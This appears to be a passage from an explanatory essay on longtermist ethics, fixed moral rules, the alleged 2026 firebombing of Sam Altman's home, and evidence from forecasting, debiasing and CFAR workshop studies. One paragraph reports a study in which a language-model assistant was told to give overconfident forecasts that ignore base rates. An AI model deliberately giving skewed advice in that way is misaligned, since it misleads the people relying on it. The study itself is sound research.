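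If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation, which seems to justify almost any harm done to achieve it. Cremer and Kemp were concerned about, among other things, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which discusses preventive policing and worldwide surveillance as ways to stop individuals from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. They wanted more democratic control over such decisions and a greater variety of people studying them.

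Bostrom's defenders can answer that he analysed what surveillance might achieve without concluding that it would be a good idea overall. Others in the field have explicitly warned against extreme measures. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord tells readers not to act unilaterally or without integrity, because one person who does could discredit the whole cause. These warnings matter, but they don't fully answer the criticism, because a reader can accept the arithmetic and ignore them.

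A better answer is that a permanent world dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. If global surveillance lowered the risk of a fatal pandemic by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by two, the same arithmetic would count heavily against it. Governments have also abused emergency powers over threats far smaller than extinction, without any theory about future generations, so abandoning the techno-utopian approach would not remove the danger. Cremer and Kemp could reply that people who propose an emergency measure are likely to underestimate the risk of dictatorship. This worry is much like Yudkowsky's, and it supports both fixed limits and their remedy of giving outsiders a say. Democratic control can't replace those limits, though, because a majority can also approve terrible things.

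### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026, people who warn about extinction from AI faced a case of alleged violence. Authorities say that early on 10 April a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set an outside gate alight. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, Associated Press, 2026). Nobody was hurt (*Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, Bloomberg, 2026).

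State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes, and he also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to the attempted murder and attempted arson charges on 5 May. Rodriguez reports that court filings cite writings in which he called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

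A single case, with disputed facts and a possible illness, can't show whether talk of extinction makes violence more likely. But it raises the question of what someone who believes in the danger should think of such an act. By 14 April, LessWrong readers were discussing the essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and one of them linked to *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. There Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone, had used murder as an example of what people should not do even for the good of the tribe.

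Violence against an executive also looks useless for preventing extinction. For a killing to help, it would have to slow the company, competitors would have to refrain from taking the company's place, and the public would have to become more willing to restrict AI. It seems more likely that the company would appoint a successor and that politicians would begin to associate warnings about AI with terrorism. Critch's argument about fear also applies, because researchers who feel threatened have less reason to listen to critics or share evidence of danger with them.

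Some opponents of private violence support force by governments. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training very powerful AI and said that states should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on data centres. A treaty sets out in advance what is forbidden, so a company can avoid an airstrike by obeying it, whereas a private attacker's targets can't obey a rule they don't know about. A treaty also needs the agreement of many people who have heard the objections. These differences answer critics who find the position inconsistent, but they don't show that the policy is wise, because governments can still be wrong and an airstrike could start a war.

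### When a fixed rule gives the wrong answer

Philosophers test rules like these with cases such as a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes one innocent person into its path. Yudkowsky suggests replying that humans can never be as certain of the facts as the case requires. He admits that this is a dodge, because people do sometimes face such choices. Every legal system, for example, accepts some risk of jailing the innocent to jail the guilty.

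*Ethical Injunctions* gives a harder case from the Second World War. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs planted explosives on a ferry carrying heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman found them on board and agreed to keep quiet when they said they were hiding from the Gestapo. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but thanked him and left. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably would not have built a bomb anyway, yet he can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs. He stops short of endorsing injunctions that hold in every possible situation.

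So a fixed rule will sometimes forbid the right action. In the earlier example, a rule against the harm prevents 90 justified acts for every 1,998 unjustified ones. The rule does more good than harm unless the justified acts matter far more on average. The ferry case differs from most situations in which people invoke an emergency. The saboteurs belonged to an organised resistance in a declared war, and they had asked their superiors in London whether the operation justified the harm it would cause, so several people with different information had reached the same verdict.

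Breaking a rule in exceptional cases can also destroy the benefits of having it. A person planning a murder will confess to a priest only if they expect the priest to keep the secret, so a priest who would break that confidence to save a life might never hear the confession. Similarly, an AI company may show its unpublished safety results to an outside researcher who never leaks, but not to one who would leak whenever it seemed important enough. A researcher who considers leaking counts the gain from one disclosure and may overlook the information that companies would have shared later.

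Rules can include exceptions if people write them down in advance. Most people who think lying is wrong would lie to a Gestapo officer to protect someone hiding in their house, and a rule against deception can include that exception. The biologists might likewise agree to break a confidentiality agreement if a laboratory conceals an infection among its staff. Such an exception is much safer than one for "extreme circumstances", because it depends on a fact that other people can check.

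## Whether training in these habits improves judgement

Training in these habits helps only if people can learn them, still use them months later on unfamiliar problems, and make better decisions about existential risk as a result. Good trials show that people can learn some of the habits. Few trials have looked for lasting effects outside the classroom, and none of the trials described below measured decisions about existential risk.

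### Forecasting courses

Some of the best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first year, when it randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. Some took a 45-minute probability course, which taught them to look for comparable past events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others took a course of similar length in imagining scenarios, and the rest had no training. Within each training condition, some people worked in teams and others worked alone, with or without seeing other people's forecasts. All of them then spent about eight months making forecasts, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

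The project used Brier scores, which add up the squared errors in a forecast. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open.

| Group | No training | Probability course |
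|---|---|---|
| Working alone, first year | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams, first year | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Working alone, second year | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams, second year | 0.32 | 0.28 |

If a forecaster always gave the same probability to whatever ended up happening, raising it from 55% to 58% would improve their score from 0.40 to 0.36. That gain is modest, but large for 45 minutes' work. Joining a team helped more than taking the course. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, scored 0.19.

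*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of these tournaments. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6–11%, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament, though they could reread the material and were making the kind of forecast it described. Experience alone was a poor substitute for training, since taking part in an earlier year did not make people significantly more accurate.

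In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which of the course's principles they had used in each explanation. Forecasts that used comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past events, were more accurate than the others. This correlation doesn't show that using comparison classes improved accuracy, since people may use them mostly when good ones are available. Comparison classes are little help in estimating the risk of human extinction, which has no close precedents.

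Average Brier scores are also a poor measure of how well people judge rare disasters. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. The error worsens their expected score by only 2 × (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00016, while the course improved scores by about 250 times as much. A course could therefore make people better forecasters on average and still leave their estimates of rare disasters at a tenth of the true risk.

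### Games, videos and university classes

Other trials have tried to reduce particular biases. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a computer game with an instructional video. The game gave players practice and personal feedback on their mistakes. One of its targets was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, as people did in Wason's 2-4-6 task. *Video games improve decision making*, from City, University of London, reports that in the first of two experiments the game reduced three biases by about 46% immediately and 35% at least two months later, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. The improvement extended to kinds of problem the training had not covered.

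Participants in such an experiment know that someone is testing their reasoning. Sellier and colleagues (2019) avoided this by having 290 graduate students play one of the games either before or after solving a business case in an ordinary course, without telling them that the case was a test. Those who played first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution. This is some of the best evidence that debiasing carries over to real work, although PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out that it is a single field experiment and needs repeating.

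*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a review of the research, found only twelve studies that had retested people at least two weeks after training, and only one that had tested them on different tasks and in different contexts. Eleven of the twelve used games or videos, often aimed at the same biases.

The largest recent review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in total. Briefly's *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?* describes the average improvement as small but significant. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by the same researchers, explains that games worked better than lectures, which give people no practice, and that teaching several biases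 together worked better than teaching them one at a time. Training with good feedback was effective against overconfidence.

A much longer course had larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes, 397 in total. The teachers began with easy cases to get students to commit to a rule, then spent the semester on harder cases in which the rule was less obvious. Each rule came with a rhyme, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." The class reduced four biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the improvement was still there 16 months later on new questions. It did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

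One of the four biases was honouring sunk costs, which might keep someone in a career because of the years they already spent on it. The students chose their own classes, so those who chose critical thinking may have been keener to improve. Still, Bishop and colleagues tested everyone at the start of the semester and checked whether the trained students had simply become more sceptical of everything. Training in existential risk needs the same check, because someone who rejects every plan will reject the bad ones without having better judgement.

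Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested more than half of the analysts who assess dangers such as floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents for one European government (71 people), along with 118 master's students. Both groups took a 40-minute training session, which included an exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, but the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. The researchers also didn't check whether the analysts' risk estimates became more accurate.

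### Structured techniques and AI assistants

Intelligence agencies teach analysts step-by-step procedures known as structured analytic techniques. In one, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This resembles the search for reasons to reverse a plan. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the technique in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* and found that analysts who had learned it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not, although they were better at judging which information was useful. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

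The scenario course in the Good Judgment Project also resembled the training that intelligence analysts already receive, and it improved accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found it less effective than the probability course, but Chang and colleagues, who counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions, found no difference between the two. An organisation therefore can't assume that a procedure works because it looks rigorous. Averaging several people's estimates has better support and doesn't require anyone to change how they think.

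People can also get help from AI without learning anything themselves. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six events with the help of a language model. Two assistants each improved accuracy by about a quarter compared with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The researchers had told one to forecast well and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates, yet the second helped almost as much as the first. Finding out whether people had learned to forecast better would require testing them again without the assistant. Averaging people's forecasts will help less if they all consult the same model.

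### CFAR's follow-up of its participants

CFAR's workshops were more ambitious than any of these courses. They aimed to help people think and act better throughout their lives. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports the most detailed attempt to measure the results. CFAR surveyed 196 people shortly before they attended a four-day workshop in 2014 or 2015, and 135 of them completed another survey about a year later. The table shows some of the changes, measured in standard deviations, with improvements as positive numbers.

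| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and finishing projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Belief in one's ability to succeed | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Openness to ideas | 0.06 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |

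Thirteen of the study's 24 main measures improved significantly, when chance would produce one or two. But the study had no control group. Keys explains that a randomised study would have required finding people who wanted to attend and then keeping them away for a year.

Keys looked for other explanations instead. If participants had been improving steadily anyway, those who waited longer before the second survey should have improved more, and they had not. But the shortest wait was 190 days, so this comparison can't rule out that people signed up at a low point and recovered before the second survey. Keys also asked the staff whether participants tended to arrive at a low or high point. Their average answer was close to neutral, but it reflected only five people's impressions. If the 61 people who didn't respond had not changed, the true effects would be 69% of those in the table.

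Keys put less trust in the two largest improvements. The workshops had taught people that it is good to plan for obstacles and to let emotions help them, so participants may have learned which answer to give. CFAR was also surveying participants' friends, which is a better way to find out whether others had noticed a change.

The study provides almost no evidence about reasoning. It tested for four biases or errors, giving each test to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards so that nobody answered the same question twice. Even before the workshop, participants showed no significant bias on the tests of calibration, anchoring and the effects of wording. The remaining test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried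 one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married then she is looking at George, and if she isn't then Jack is looking at her. The share who got it right was 34% before the workshop and 43% afterwards. With about 61 people in each group, this result is consistent with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

The workshops probably contributed to the improvements in well-being and work, but this study doesn't show that they improved people's judgement. Keys notes that people's epistemics (how they form beliefs) and their impact on the world were not a focus.

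CFAR did not do much to fill this gap. In Open Philanthropy's *Metrics and Milestones*, which sets out CFAR's plans for a grant, it promised to publish its metrics within a year and explain how each related to its mission. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* later complained that CFAR's latest impact report did not seem to track the standard measures from 2015. Some of those involved also disagreed about what counts as evidence. A commenter in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* recalled that one of CFAR's founders, who had since left, seemed confused when asked for proof of his ideas about introspection that an outsider could verify, and could only offer evidence such as feeling much better. Even if that was true, people selling a useless technique would say it too.

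### Why CFAR did not get further

Anna Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, offers "personal guesswork" about why CFAR made less progress than people had hoped towards a rationality that helps with problems such as AI risk. She thinks the main problem was weak feedback from the outside world. Staff kept a class if they found it convincing and if students liked it and seemed to change in ways the staff approved of, but they rarely checked whether it helped anyone solve a difficult problem. Checking is slow and unpredictable, and it doesn't make a class more impressive to the people in the room, so instructors who skipped it tended to attract more attention.

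Salamon had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep CFAR honest, since only techniques that worked would help humanity survive. But it took far too long to find out whether a technique helped with AI safety. CFAR could see much sooner whether people were moving into AI safety careers or deferring to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk from advanced AI. Programmes for MIRI's researchers were a partial exception, because staff could sometimes see whether a technique had helped with a research problem.

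Salamon's main example is internal double crux, in which someone holds the double crux conversation with themselves. A person who accepts the arguments about AI but doesn't feel that the danger is real would let these two sides argue until they agreed. She developed it partly from the way mathematicians keep questioning a proof until the result feels obvious. But she admits she featured it prominently in workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. She now suspects it often helped people talk themselves out of correct doubts. "Bob", for example, had burned out working on AI safety. After a session with Salamon he was no longer very worried about burnout, returned to the work, and burned out again about a year later.

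In 2016, when CFAR announced its focus on existential risk, a lawyer who had donated to it and attended one of its first camps made a similar prediction. The lawyer argued that if nearly everyone at CFAR worked and socialised with people who cared about AI risk, they would be tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that supported that concern. It would also be hard to tell which methods worked, because AI risk has no measure of progress like global temperature for climate change.

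A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this could happen even if every instructor is sincere. Suppose staff try ten exercises that improve reasoning and ten that merely persuade, and keep those that leave most participants more worried about AI. If 30% of the first kind and 80% of the second pass this test, the staff will keep three exercises that improve reasoning and eight that merely persuade. If AI really is dangerous, more of the exercises that improve reasoning might pass, perhaps also 80%. Both kinds would then pass equally often, so the test still wouldn't help the staff tell them apart.

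Salamon's account supports the donor's prediction for at least one technique, but it doesn't show that CFAR should have avoided AI altogether. In a 2016 reply to the donor, another reader argued that people can plan together more easily when they know that everyone around them is committed to AI safety. That helps a campaign, but a school of reasoning needs students who might conclude that its teachers are wrong.

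Others judged CFAR more kindly. One commenter on *Comment reply* thought it had got "quite far", and worried that readers would remember the post only as an explanation of how CFAR failed. The commenter suspected that some of the trouble came from being in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people who persuade others can gain a lot of money and influence. A participant reported a permanent increase in their sense of agency. Another reader had avoided the workshops as "far too culty" but found the handbook full of useful tips. *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact* concludes that CFAR was generally good for participants but did somewhat poorly on its main goals, which fits the 2015 results well.

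### Harms

Training can make a decision worse by correcting only one of two errors that cancel out. A commenter on Salamon's post gives the example of people who underestimate how long projects will take but care too little about distant rewards. Suppose a project will take 15 hours and its eventual benefit is worth 20 hours of work. Someone who expects it to take 10 hours and values the benefit at only 12 will rightly do it. If a course teaches them to expect 15 hours, they will skip a worthwhile project.

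Courses can also increase confidence more than ability. A year after training, CFAR's participants believed more strongly in their ability to succeed, but the study detected no improvement in their reasoning. That belief may help someone finish a project, but it is less useful for deciding whether to publish a dangerous paper. The Good Judgment Project's course, by contrast, reduced overconfidence. The project also showed forecasters their scores, but CFAR could not score decisions about a person's life or about AI.

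The most serious accounts concern small groups that formed around rationalist ideas. The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and CFAR was one of its best-known organisations. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), in the magazine *Asterisk*, draws on Brennan's interviews with ten people connected to such groups. The most notorious group, the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, which was separate from CFAR, some researchers spent hours at a time examining one another's minds, and several groups there came to believe in demons.

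Brennan, who is also a rationalist, thinks the beliefs themselves did much of the damage. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously and act on them, even against convention. This can be valuable, and some rationalists recognised the dangers of COVID-19 and AI early. But a mistaken theory does more harm when people live by it. At Leverage, someone who was only briefly annoyed with their partner might report during an exercise that they didn't love them, and then end the relationship.

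People who distrust ordinary experts may also start looking for someone wiser. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." In some groups, people worked, lived and socialised together, so everyone they might have asked for a second opinion already agreed with them. The stakes added to the pressure, because someone who believes that humanity may soon die out, and that their own depression is stopping them from helping, may accept almost any treatment that promises to cure the depression. Salamon describes a related danger at CFAR, where staff could come to regard reluctance to help the cause as a psychological problem they were entitled to fix.

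Brennan considers the community remarkably functional as a whole. One member of an early group house arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and the people there helped him learn programming and recover. A former member of one of the abusive groups said that being trusted to run a building project had shown him what he could do. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Ten interviews about troubled groups can't show whether that is true, because nobody has counted how many rationalists came to harm or compared them with similar people elsewhere.

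In the 2015 survey, the average participant became slightly happier and more emotionally stable, which is somewhat reassuring. But the survey was too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a workshop seriously harmed one person in a hundred, there would be about a 26% chance (0.99¹³⁵) that none of the 135 respondents had been harmed. People who had been harmed might also have been less willing to fill in the second survey.

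Brennan's interviews suggest that groups did better when they had a practical aim, such as writing software or building something, and worse when they spent their time analysing one another. Brennan advises people to keep friends outside the group, to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to distrust long abstract arguments, especially any that conclude that hurting someone is all right. Brennan thinks CFAR mostly avoided the worst patterns. It tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour and kept the techniques that seemed to make people happier and better off. Salamon criticises CFAR for relying on much the same kind of feedback. Both can be right, since checking that people are happy may protect them from harm without showing that they reason better.

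### What a good test would look like

Researchers can use problems with known answers to test whether a course's graduates are better at the separate steps of reasoning about existential risk. They cannot evaluate the course by counting the catastrophes its graduates prevented.

To test whether their training improves judgement, workshop organisers would need to assign people at random. If a workshop has twice as many suitable applicants as places, a lottery creates a control group without turning away anyone who would otherwise have attended. The applicants who lose should get a different course of the same length, perhaps on the history of science, because some of the benefit of a workshop may come from spending four days with interesting people. The trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, or 64 in each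 group for an improvement of 0.5.

To test training in the search for crucial considerations, researchers could collect 20 real plans from medicine or foreign aid whose results are known but not famous. Ten should have done harm for a reason that a careful reader could find in the file, and ten should have worked. Participants would decide which plans to stop. Suppose untrained people stop five of the harmful plans and three of the good ones, while trained people stop seven and five. The trained people stopped two more of each, so they may only have become more suspicious. If they stopped seven harmful plans and still only three good ones, that would be an improvement in judgement.

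Participants could also make short-range forecasts about AI or laboratory safety, and play games like those in the experiments on the unilateralist's curse. Some of the tests should come a year later, and without warning, like the business case that Sellier and colleagues used. People who didn't teach the course should score the answers without knowing who took it.

The donor's objection needs a separate test. Researchers could give half the graduates new evidence that makes an AI catastrophe look more likely, and the other half evidence that makes it look less likely. If the course improves reasoning, the two groups' estimates should move in opposite directions, by amounts that match the strength of the evidence. If both groups become more worried, the course has probably taught them a conclusion.

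One commenter on Salamon's post had hoped that CFAR would invent "rationality trials", challenges that are hard to cheat at and predict success in real situations. Another replied that such tests are difficult to design, and suggested that colleagues rate one another on qualities such as open-mindedness. Ratings are easy to collect, but they reward people for seeming open-minded. They would be more useful for detecting harm, especially if they came from friends outside the group, who might be the first to notice that someone had become anxious, isolated or unwilling to disagree with a teacher.

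Even an excellent result would not fully show that graduates can judge plans about existential risk, because most of those plans don't have known outcomes, as the plans in the test do. A poor result would be easier to interpret. If graduates can't spot the flaw in a failed health programme with all the evidence in front of them, there is little reason to trust them to find one in a plan for advanced AI.
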